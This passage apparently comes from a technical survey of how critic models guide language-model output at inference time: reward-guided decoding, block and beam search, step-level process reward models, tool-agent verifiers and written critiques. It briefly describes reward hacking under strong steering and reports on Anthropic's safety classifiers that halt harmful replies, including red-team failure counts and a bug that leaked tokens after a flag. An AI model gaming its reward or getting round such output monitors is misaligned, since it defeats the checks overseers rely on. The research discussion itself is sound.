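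new probability ∝ p × π^(1/β)

Their β is the inverse of the one in the leaflet example, so a small value means strong steering. With several critics, each has its own π and exponent.

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function has an equivalent in this form. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The proof covers distributions over whole answers, but the system draws one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at every position, so it only approximates the ideal distribution.

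The approximation worked well in practice. On 300 prompts from a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's reply in 65% of cases and ARGS's in 26%. GenARM did about as well (48% to 45%) as direct preference optimisation, a common way of retraining the generator itself on comparisons. In longer replies on another benchmark, ARGS often produced gibberish, as one would expect if its scores for partial text were unreliable.

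| Method | How it scores a candidate token | Seconds to write 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | Reads off the reward model's probability | 7.3 |
| ARGS | Runs an ordinary reward model on the unfinished text | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | Writes 20 more tokens after each of ten candidates, then scores the results | 130.5 |

These timings are for a generator and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each, on one graphics processor. A critic as large as the generator roughly doubles the computation per token. A 7-billion-parameter critic guiding a 70-billion-parameter generator adds only about a tenth, and in that setting GenARM achieved more than 70% of the improvement that retraining the large model would have brought. GenARM also beat best-of-16 with much less computation.

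Running a separate model for every preference takes a lot of computation when there are many preferences. *PARM* (2025) instead trains one reward model that takes into account the weight given to each preference and blends the preferences inside its parameters. *UniARM* (2026) also aims for a single model. Using one model saves computation but loses one benefit of separate critics, because developers can no longer test or replace one preference without affecting the rest.

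The same design works for models that describe images. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model steers generators with 7 billion parameters or more. The reward model was trained without human labels. The generator answered each question about several altered versions of an image and combined the answers into one, which was treated as better than the original answer. Training took 0.4 hours, compared with 16.4 hours for a method that retrains the generator with human feedback, and the score on a test of whether models mention objects that aren't in the image rose by 6.7%.

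The rule multiplies two probabilities for the same token, so it works directly only if the generator and critic divide text into the same tokens. If they don't, that system converts the critic's most likely tokens back to text and then into the generator's tokens. The match is only approximate where one model splits a word that the other keeps whole.

### Choosing between blocks of text

Multiplying probabilities also requires access to them, which companies that sell a model as a service often restrict. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 using only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, which was all that OpenAI's interface returned, and still reduced the chance of toxic text from 52% to 11%. If the interface returns no probabilities, a critic can choose between short stretches of text instead.

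*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a critic to steer generation. The search keeps a few partial replies, samples several continuations of each from the generator, scores all the results and keeps the best few, repeating until the reply is complete. With four partial replies and four five-token continuations of each, the critic compares sixteen candidates per round. The generator only has to be able to continue a partial reply.

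The score compares two versions of a small model, one from before and one from after training on human preferences. It is the log ratio of the probability the tuned version gives the text so far to the probability the untuned version gives it. For an ideally tuned model, this ratio tracks the expected final reward, so it can be used to score unfinished text without a separate value model. On their own, small models won only about 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. When used to guide larger models, they raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for a much larger Llama 3 model and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

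Zhou and colleagues gave every round the same number of candidates. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, suspected that the opening of a reply matters most. Their method, AdaSearch, divides the reply into blocks of fixed length and samples more candidates for the early ones. For example, it might split twelve candidates across four blocks as six, three, two and one instead of three each.

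Quamar and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of tasks, giving AdaSearch the same computation as best-of-30. They measured how often a judge preferred each method's output to the model's ordinary output. AdaSearch scored higher in 31 of the 32 comparisons. For Mistral-7B on school maths problems, AdaSearch's win rate was 77%, against 54% for best-of-30. Spreading the candidates evenly did less well than AdaSearch, and saving most of them for the end did worst.

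This fits the leaflet example, where whether the patient reads the warning depends largely on the first word. It would fit less well if the main risk were a wrong dose in the third sentence, and Quamar and colleagues note that the extra candidates may be worth using at a plot twist or the last line of a program. A block is also an arbitrary division of the text, unlike a step of reasoning, which a critic can check for soundness.

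### Following the reward model's gradient

Like best-of-n, all these methods depend on what the generator proposes, so a critic cannot select "Speak" unless the generator proposes it. Gradient-guided methods instead use the reward model to find candidate tokens. Its gradient estimates how much the score would change if a different token were at a given position, and one backward pass gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary.

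The estimates are noisy, and using them everywhere damages the text. SEA, a 2025 method, repeatedly adjusts the logits along the gradient. In tests reported in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.03 for helpfulness without guidance, 7.34 with SEA and 8.67 with best-of-64. SEA raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 84% to 88%, but best-of-64 reached 93%.

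The system proposed in that paper, GGRO, intervenes only where the generator is unsure. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The three opening words in the leaflet example, at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, have an entropy of 0.90, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11. When entropy crosses a threshold, GGRO goes through these steps:

1. It uses the reward model's gradient to pick one "nudging" token and inserts it.
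2. The generator continues from there until it is unsure again.
3. The system repeats this a few times, each time with a new nudging token, and keeps the stretch of text with the highest reward.

With GGRO, the generator writes almost all of the text itself, which helps keep it fluent. GGRO matched or beat the earlier methods overall, and its gains were larger with an 8-billion-parameter generator than with a 3-billion-parameter one. It needs access to the reward model's internals and the generator's probabilities, so it can't be used when either model is available only as a paid service.

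### When steering makes the text worse

Raising β amplifies the critic's errors as well as its correct judgements, and fluency often suffers first. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why for critics that compare a tuned model with its untuned version. Suppose tuning raises the probability of "the" from 0.90 to 0.92 and that of an irrelevant word from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The ratio of tuned to untuned probability is 1.02 for "the" and 10 for the irrelevant word, so a system that simply maximises this ratio picks the irrelevant word and soon writes nonsense.

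They solve this by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, then maximising the ratio among the rest. DExperts similarly removes the generator's unlikely tokens before the expert and anti-expert act. With this filter, Berdoz and colleagues' method won between 59% and 95% of comparisons with best-of-2, which takes about the same computation, across six data sets and four models. In a case like the leaflet's, however, the filter removes the right word before the critic can help if the generator gives that word a very low probability. Very strong steering can also raise the critic's score without improving the text, which is a form of reward hacking.

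A lower β does not help if the critic has no useful guidance. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, studied systems in which a second, already aligned model takes over whenever the generator is unsure. They tested nine models in various pairings on six benchmarks, and many pairings scored lower than the generator alone. Results were generally worse when the second model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues think that the second model often struggles at the same points as the generator, and that its bad suggestions then lead to more uncertainty and more interventions.

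Capping interventions at 15% made difficult pairings even worse, because the cap blocked good suggestions along with bad ones. Gan and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. If the generator's top token has a probability of 0.3 and the second model's has 0.6, the second model gets about two thirds of the weight. This improved results by up to 50% on the difficult pairings. Mixing would not protect against a second model that is confident and wrong. The 20% figure may be more useful to developers because they can measure the intervention rate on a small sample before running a full evaluation.

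### Stopping the text instead of steering it

Some critics check the text as the generator writes it and can only stop it or let it continue. They don't need the generator's probabilities and can't make its wording worse, but they can't improve a reply either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such critics to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of a system that stops harmful replies while the model is writing them. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules on what is and isn't allowed, and language models used it to produce training examples for two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read the reply and predicted, after each token, whether the complete reply would be harmful. The system stopped the reply as soon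 as this prediction crossed a threshold. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused requests in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

The stop must also take effect immediately. During testing, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised a flag.

The first of three main changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is that one classifier reads the prompt and the reply together, because some replies are clearly harmful only in light of the prompt. This change alone increased the system's compute use by 50%. The second is that a classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each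 one leads to a second check, not a refusal.

Third, the first stage became a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the generator already produces internally. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations. In the final system, the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then judges those conversations by combining both scores with nearly equal weight. The two classifiers make fairly different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

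| System | Computation, relative to the first design | Share of live traffic refused | Serious failures found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

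The saving in computation is clearly large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation. The improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' version of the first design refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Almost all live traffic is harmless, so these shares are close to the rate of wrong refusals. The last column is based on too few failures to distinguish the three newer systems.

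A critic that stops text must handle unfinished text differently from one that steers it. Many harmful replies begin harmlessly, and a classifier trained to predict how a reply ends would raise its score during a harmless opening that could lead to either a good or a bad reply. That is useful for steering, but a critic that stops text can cut off a good reply after one false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed the training penalty so that the probe can rate an opening as harmless without being penalised if harm comes later. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens. If a positive score means "harmful", one score of 8 among fifteen scores of −2 gives an average of about −1.4, so the reply continues.

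Other companies use similar arrangements. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run a check that takes little compute on all traffic, then use a stronger judge for whatever it flags. Companies increasingly apply such checks to the actions of AI agents as well as to text.

The leaflet assistant's dose program could stop a reply at "up to eight a day", but by then the patient would have read the first half of the sentence. The assistant could avoid this by holding back each sentence until the program has checked it, which adds a short delay. The missing-warnings critic can't stop a reply halfway, because a missing warning may still appear later in the reply.

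## Checking intermediate steps, or waiting for the end

The leaflet assistant's replies are a few sentences long, so checking them only at the end wastes little computation. But a solution to a hard maths problem may have ten steps, and a coding agent may take more than forty actions. If the second step is wrong, the generator may waste the rest of its computation. Checking every step can prevent this if the critic scores unfinished solutions reliably, which depends largely on the labels used to train it.

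### Where step labels come from

A step label can record whether the reasoning so far is sound, or how likely the generator is to reach a right answer from there. The two often differ. If the generator has just made a slip that it usually catches a few lines later, its reasoning so far is unsound but it still has a good chance of success. On a very hard problem, it can take a sound first step and still have almost no chance of reaching the right answer. Labels that record the chance of success are the ones needed to guide search, while a person looking for the fault in a proof needs labels that record soundness.

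The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. People read maths solutions and marked the steps as right or wrong, which is slow and expensive. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that the annotators stopped at the first mistake, so the data contain almost nothing about what happens afterwards, including whether the solution recovers.

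Math-Shepherd (2024) replaced human annotators with sampling. The generator completes the solution several times from the step being labelled, and a program counts how many of the final answers are right. If six out of eight are, the step's estimated chance of success is 0.75. No person has to read the solutions, but labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes about 80 continuations. The labels also depend on the generator that wrote the continuations. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) notes that being able to reach the right answer from a step doesn't make the step correct, so a wrong step can get a good label.

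TIPS, the method in that paper, needs only a right-or-wrong label for each whole solution. The critic reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not, and the step marks don't directly affect the reward. During training, the critic generates several assessments of each solution, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, including their reasoning and step marks.

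One of the paper's examples asks for 0 raised to a very large power. The solution uses the rule that any positive number to the power 0 is 1, and answers 1. A critic that checks this step will detect that the solution swapped the base and the exponent, and predict that the answer is wrong. Training rewards this correct prediction, which reinforces the checking that led to it.

This works only if the steps largely determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues make the condition exact with a lower bound, measured in bits:

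information about the steps in the critic's reasoning ≥ H(outcome) − H(error rate) − H(outcome, given the steps)

H stands for uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the critic starts reasoning, the second comes from how often the critic's prediction is wrong, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would still be to somebody who knew which steps were valid. Suppose half the solutions are right (1 bit) and the critic is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). In maths the third term might be 0.1 bits, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. For an agent that can fail by never taking a necessary action, the third term might be 0.5 bits, which would lower the bound to 0.03 bits.

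Fan and colleagues tested critics on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or report that there isn't one.

| Base model | Step labels used in training | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | No training, only a prompt | 63.8 |
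| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Sampled continuations, with noise filtering | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None; outcomes only (TIPS) | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No training, only a prompt | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None; outcomes only (TIPS) | 85.2 |

TIPS needed only 3,200 labelled solutions, and its better critic beat a prompted GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3). The labels are only part of the explanation, because TIPS critics also write out their reasoning before scoring, unlike the critics trained on sampled continuations. When Fan and colleagues removed this reasoning, the gain from training fell from 13.9 points to 0.7.

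The improvement also did little for choosing between finished answers. When picking the best of eight solutions, the Thinking model averaged 72.8% with no training and 73.3% with TIPS, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and 78.1% for pass@8. On agent tasks, TIPS raised the same model's accuracy at locating the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in maths, as the bound would suggest. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base, the critic's predictions of the outcome kept improving during training, but its step marks got worse after an early peak, probably because it had learned a shortcut to the outcome.

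Gan and colleagues combine a small amount of human labelling with many outcome labels. Their critic, RSP, estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks sound reasoning, and that it repairs unsound reasoning. If s is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, then

probability of being sound after the step = s × (1 − break) + (1 − s) × repair

With s = 0.9, a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.5, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Because each value is used to calculate the next, a label on the final answer can adjust the estimates for every earlier step. RSP used a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for each human-labelled one.

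### Searching with step scores

Beam search is the simplest way to use step scores. It follows the same procedure as Weak-to-Strong Search but cuts the text at the end of each step, usually at a blank line, instead of after a fixed number of tokens. For example, if the system keeps four partial solutions and generates six possible next steps for each, the critic scores 24 candidates per round and the system keeps the best four. If the system keeps only one partial solution, the procedure becomes greedy search.

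Beam search never goes back to a partial solution it has discarded. Tree search can. The best-first version keeps every partial solution in memory and always extends the one with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search repeats a cycle of four stages:

1. It walks down the tree from the problem, favouring branches that have scored well but sometimes trying neglected ones.
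2. It adds new next steps at the end of that branch.
3. The generator finishes the solution from there.
4. The critic scores the finished solution, and the system uses the score to update the average of every branch on the path.

The third stage lets this method rely entirely on scores for finished solutions, even when deciding where to search. As a result, the method has to generate far more text.

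### Changing the interval between checks

Beam search checks after every step and best-of-n checks once, at the end. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, treat them as the same method with a different interval, g, between checks. Their method, VG-Search, works in a loop:

1. The critic scores the candidates, and the system keeps the best B₁.
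2. The generator extends each survivor by g − 1 steps with no checks.
3. It then writes B₂ alternatives for the next step of each, which become the new candidates.

The method is beam search when g = 1, since the second stage then does nothing, and best-of-n when g spans the whole solution and there are no extra alternatives.

If a solution has L steps, the computation comes to

steps generated = B₁ × (g − 1 + B₂) × L / g

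steps scored = B₁ × B₂ × L / g

For a twelve-step solution with 16 survivors and four alternatives each, checking every step means generating and scoring 768 steps. Checking every third step means generating 384 and scoring 256. Most of the saving comes from the generator, because it produces only one continuation per survivor at each unchecked step.

Checking less often can also improve the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator and a small critic, checking every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Checking every step took four times as much computation and reached 87.5%. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the critic's scores changed by less than 1% of their range over two steps, so many of the checks added little new information. Dividing an argument at blank lines is also arbitrary, and a longer stretch may be easier to judge.

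The best interval between checks depends on the generator. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model with no special maths training, did best on MATH-500 with a check at every step. Longer intervals tended to work better with larger computing budgets, and with a large budget, a bigger critic used every second step did better than a small one used at every step. Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on problems from AIME, a much harder competition, longer intervals often worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic's step scores may be less useful on AIME.

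They then chose the interval separately for each difficulty level and budget:

| Candidates | Best-of-n | Beam search | Interval chosen on separate problems | Computation compared with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 59% |

The paper's main reported gain, 3.6 points over best-of-n, comes from choosing the interval on the test problems. Choosing it on separate problems, as a developer would have to, gives 3.2 points, which is still a good result for half the computation. However, it requires knowing how difficult a problem is in advance.

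A later attempt to derive the best interval from theory is less convincing. In *GRACE* (*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*), Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) model a trade-off in which frequent checks give better scores but leave less of the budget for generating candidates. They conclude that larger budgets favour more frequent checks, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues mostly found. Their own results don't fully support this either, since best-of-n beat beam search by 89.7% to 87.4% on easy problems with the larger budget. The paper also defines difficulty as the chance that a sampled solution is correct, then treats higher values as harder. Its algorithm writes every solution in full before choosing, so it can't save computation by abandoning bad solutions early, which is the main reason to check intermediate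 steps.

### Does guided search beat picking at the end?

The broadest direct comparison is in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025). It covers 23 sets of maths problems, from primary school arithmetic to AIME, and uses one generator (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct) with the 7-billion-parameter step critic from the same family.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated, in millions |
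|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 options per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 options per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Best beam search, 4 kept and 6 options each | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |
| Pass@8 | 79.8% | 82 |

The gap between best-of-8 and beam search is not statistically significant, so it is safest to treat them as tied, though beam search generated two and a half times as much text. One set of science questions lowered Monte Carlo tree search's average, because it scored 32% there while best-of-8 scored 74%. Without that set, the two averages are within half a point of each other, but Monte Carlo tree search still generated eleven times as much text. Best-first search kept returning to short partial solutions with high scores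 and reached a final answer only about half the time.

Pass@8 was seven points above best-of-8, so the generator produced correct answers that the critic failed to pick. The critic's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problems unlike the critic's training data.

Unreliable early scores damage search more than final selection. Best-of-8 uses the critic once, at the end, where its scores are most accurate, while beam search uses it from the first step. Beam search also can't recover a good partial solution after discarding it. If a good partial solution has a 95% chance of being kept at each check, it has only about a 60% chance of being kept through ten. Keeping several partial solutions helps, but after a few rounds they may all descend from the same early step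 and share its mistake.

Search also gives the critic many more chances to be wrong. Over a typical solution, beam search with 24 candidates per round picks from more than 200 scores, while best-of-8 picks from eight. The highest scores tend to include those the critic has overestimated, which would explain why greedy search did no better with 20 options per step than with six. The tests of RSP are consistent with this. When Gan and colleagues trained their critic without outcome labels, accuracy fell by 12.5 points in beam search but only 2.4 in best-of-n. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in beam search and 0.8 in best-of-n. The two tests used different problems and generators, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are large.

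Cinquin and colleagues tested only one generator and one critic, and results differ with other generators. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) used the same critic with six generators on MATH-500. Both methods had 64 candidates at each step, so they generated roughly similar amounts of text.

| Generator | One attempt | Best-of-64 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 53.6% |
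| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |

Beam search did better with the four ordinary models, most clearly with the weakest. It did worse with the two R1 models, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length. A likely reason is that such models write out failed ideas before correcting them. A critic that gives a failed idea a low score can make the system discard the solution just before the correction. Most of the strongest current models reason in this way, so the last two rows may be a better guide to them than the first four.

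### Step scores as probabilities

If step scores were accurate probabilities, a system could also use them to decide how much work a problem deserves. When each attempt has a chance p of success, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one right answer is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

With p = 0.3 and C = 0.99, the formula gives 13 attempts. If the critic wrongly estimates p as 0.9, the formula gives only two, and the chance of getting at least one right answer falls to 51%.

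Park and colleagues found that step critics make this kind of mistake. The critics' scores were too optimistic, especially with weak generators and hard problems. This is expected, since the critic has no information about which model will finish the solution. With the original scores, the formula allowed roughly one attempt per question instead of 64, and the benefit of best-of-n disappeared.

To correct the scores, the researchers had each generator finish partial solutions to 500 training questions many times, then retrained the critic's final layer to predict the success rate. The new layer outputs a range, and the system uses the low end, which the true rate should exceed about nine times in ten. On MATH-500, this cut the number of attempts to between 23% and 64% of the original and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. On AIME problems, the system usually used nearly all 64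 attempts, which is sensible because most attempts at these problems fail.

The same correction helped beam search in the case where beam search had done worst. When the corrected scores determined how many continuations to generate, R1-Llama-8B rose from 70.2% to 85.4% with only 40% as many continuations. The model evidently benefited from searching less, which fits the idea that a wide search selects for the critic's mistakes.

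### Steps that are actions

In an agent's work, a step is an action, such as running a command or searching a database. Critics trained on maths are of little use for judging these actions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 decisions by agents that use software tools. For each, a critic sees what has happened so far and chooses between a correct action and a plausible wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Three critics trained on maths scored between 51% and 53%, while a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75%.

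The wrong actions often match what the user wanted but break one of the tool's rules. In one case, a user asks an agent to copy files into a folder. A copy command with the full path fails because the tool works only on files in the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first. A critic can't learn to notice this kind of error from maths solutions.

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on tool use, and it had the highest score on the benchmark, 79%. Its lead comes from one of the four sources of test cases, where it scored 86% and Haiku scored 46%. The critic had trained on other cases from that source. On the two sources it had not trained on, Haiku scored higher, 92% to 85% and 93% to 73%. When Li and colleagues used critics to choose the best of eight candidates, the agent often did worse with a critic that scored below 50% on the benchmark than with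 no critic.

Complete attempts also take a lot of compute when the model takes actions, because a coding agent rereads its growing history before each one. Running three attempts takes three times as much compute as running one. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating alternatives only for steps that look doubtful. A small critic scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent goes ahead. If not, the agent proposes alternatives, the critic scores them all, and the agent takes the best of three.

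The critic is a 4-billion-parameter model. For its training data, Zou and colleagues took 500 successful runs by stronger agents and had weak and strong models propose different actions at each step. They executed the proposed actions, and GPT-5.6 scored them using the results. The critic learned to predict the scores without access to the results. The best version writes a short rubric for the action before scoring it.

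They tested this on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the generator.

| Method | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0% | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Generator chooses among three finished attempts | None until the end | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Generator checks its own actions | 100% | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 |
| Small critic at every step | 100% | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 |
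| Untrained small critic, doubtful steps only | 12.61% | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Trained small critic, doubtful steps only | 3.43% | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 |

Always choosing the best of three finished attempts would have solved 82.2% of tasks, so the generator, choosing with a method called LLM-as-a-Verifier, achieved very little of the possible gain. The differences in cost are much clearer than the differences in success. Selective checking raised the success rate by 1.73 points, or about nine tasks out of 500, and the error ranges overlap. With a version of the critic that gave only a score and checked 0.45% of steps, roughly 105 in the whole test, the agent still appeared to solve seven more tasks than it did alone, though some of that is probably luck. Zou and colleagues also tuned the threshold on 202 tasks that seem to come from the same 500.

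The results with a second generator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are somewhat reassuring because the test kept one fixed threshold and used a critic that had never trained on that model's actions. Selective checking raised the success rate from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. Choosing among three finished attempts reached 74.30%, but at 4.19 times the cost.

Checking more often did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. On the 202 tasks, the agent alone solved 68.5%. The score-only critic raised this to 72.3% when it checked about one step in 200, but lowered it to 67.2% when it checked every step. It had been trained on clearly different actions from different models, but in use it had to choose between three similar proposals from a single model. In a pilot study, telling the generator that a critic would choose among its proposals, and asking for varied ones, cut the success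 rate by more than five points. The agent seems to have spent its effort producing alternatives instead of exploring the code.

### What each kind of check costs

Zou and colleagues give approximate formulas for the cost of both approaches. Let x be the cost of everything the generator reads in a normal run and y the cost of everything it writes. Choosing among n finished attempts costs

n × (x + y) + cost of judging

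Comparing n actions at a share c of the steps costs

(1 − z) × { x × [1 + αc(n − 1)] + y × [1 + c(n − 1)] + c × (x + βy) } + cost of deciding when to check

The first term in the curly brackets covers reading. Companies charge less for text the model has just read, and α is that reduced price as a fraction of the full one. The second term covers writing, including the extra proposals. The third covers the critic's reading and writing, where β is how much it writes compared with the generator. Better actions can shorten the run, and z is the fraction saved.

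Suppose reading makes up 80% of the compute used in a run, α is 0.2, β is 2 and n is 3. If checking doesn't shorten the run, a run with every step checked uses 2.92 times as much compute as a normal run, and one with 5% of steps checked uses 1.10 times as much. Three finished attempts use 3 times as much, plus the compute for judging them. To offset the extra compute, checking every step would have to shorten the run by 66%, and checking 5% of steps by 9%. The largest reduction in the tests was 19%.

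These figures assume that the critic costs as much per token as the generator. Zou and colleagues instead counted the small critic's running cost as zero. That makes the result look better than it is, because the critic has to read every proposed action along with the history, even when it then lets the agent go ahead, and the best version runs twice per action. If the critic's total running cost were a tenth of the generator's, the total would be about 1.19 instead of 1.09. Selective checking would still be far cheaper than three full attempts, but its advantage over having no critic would be less certain.

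### Choosing when to check

A developer can settle most of this for a particular system with a few hundred tasks:

1. **Find out what there is to gain.** Generate eight finished answers per task and compare a random pick, majority voting, best-of-8 and pass@8. If pass@8 is hardly better than a random pick, no choice among these answers will help much.
2. **Test the critic on unfinished work.** Cut some of the answers off at several points, let the generator finish each one eight or more times, and compare the success rates with the critic's scores. Use the system's own kind of task, since a critic for maths may be close to guessing on tool use. This also shows whether the scores are too optimistic to use as probabilities.
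3. **Start with a check at the end.** If the early scores are poor, stay with best-of-n. If they are good, try beam search with a check every one, two and four steps. A weak generator will probably need the shortest interval. One that corrects itself as it goes needs room to do so.
4. **For an agent, check only doubtful actions.** Set the threshold on tasks that play no part in the final test. Whatever the score, check any action that would be hard to undo, such as deleting files, because choosing among finished attempts can't reverse it.
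5. **Compare methods at the same total cost.** Include the critic's running cost, and repeat the test several times. If step checks beat best-of-n by less than the results vary between runs, use best-of-n, which is easier to build and to debug.

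## Giving the generator written advice

A score can only rank texts that already exist. If the leaflet assistant's reply about warfarin scores badly, the system has to generate more replies, with no guarantee that any will be better. A critique can improve the next attempt: "The leaflet's limit is six tablets a day, not eight. The patient takes warfarin, so tell them to speak to a doctor first." The first sentence identifies an error in the draft, and the second gives the generator something to add.

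Wrong advice can also make the generator write something worse than it would have written alone, whereas a wrong score only makes the system pick the wrong one of the generator's texts. The generator also has to be able to use the advice. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models critiques of their answers in *RL4F*, and only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, could act on them. Models with 4 billion parameters can now do so.

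### Finished drafts and tasks in progress

Revising a draft is fairly safe, because the system still has the original and can return it if the revision is worse. An agent partway through a task may not be able to go back. In one test, a simulated customer wants to change both the delivery address and the watch strap on an order. Changing the strap locks the address, so an agent that starts with the strap can't finish the job. Advice to change the address first is useful only if it comes before the agent changes the strap.

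A critic that advises an agent also has to identify what matters at the current step, without knowing how the attempt will end. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tested Agent-RRM, an existing critic trained to review completed attempts, as an advisor. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on airline bookings fell from 74% to 49% when Agent-RRM advised it. In one shopping task, the customer had given up on a camera upgrade and wanted to cancel the order, but Agent-RRM was still commenting on the agent's search for cameras. The agent then passed the customer to a human, although it could have cancelled the order itself.

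### Imitation, repaired outputs and human comparisons

The simplest way to train a critique writer is to have it imitate written critiques. For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected replies to answers on Stack Exchange and Reddit. They looked for replies that contained words such as "incorrect" or that led the author to edit the answer. They kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if the reply had more votes than the answer. Paid experts wrote another 1,317 critiques.

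The resulting critic, Shepherd, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 8,000 examples. Human raters preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 49.6% of the time. Compared with ChatGPT, Shepherd gave more of the most helpful suggestions but also misjudged more answers. The study measured raters' preferences but did not test whether the critiques improved the answers.

Akyürek and colleagues trained a critic with 770 million parameters to improve the answers of a frozen GPT-3. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the critic wrote a critique, GPT-3 revised its answer, and the critic's reward was the similarity between the revised answer and a reference answer. One of GPT-3's tasks was to put a list of words in alphabetical order.

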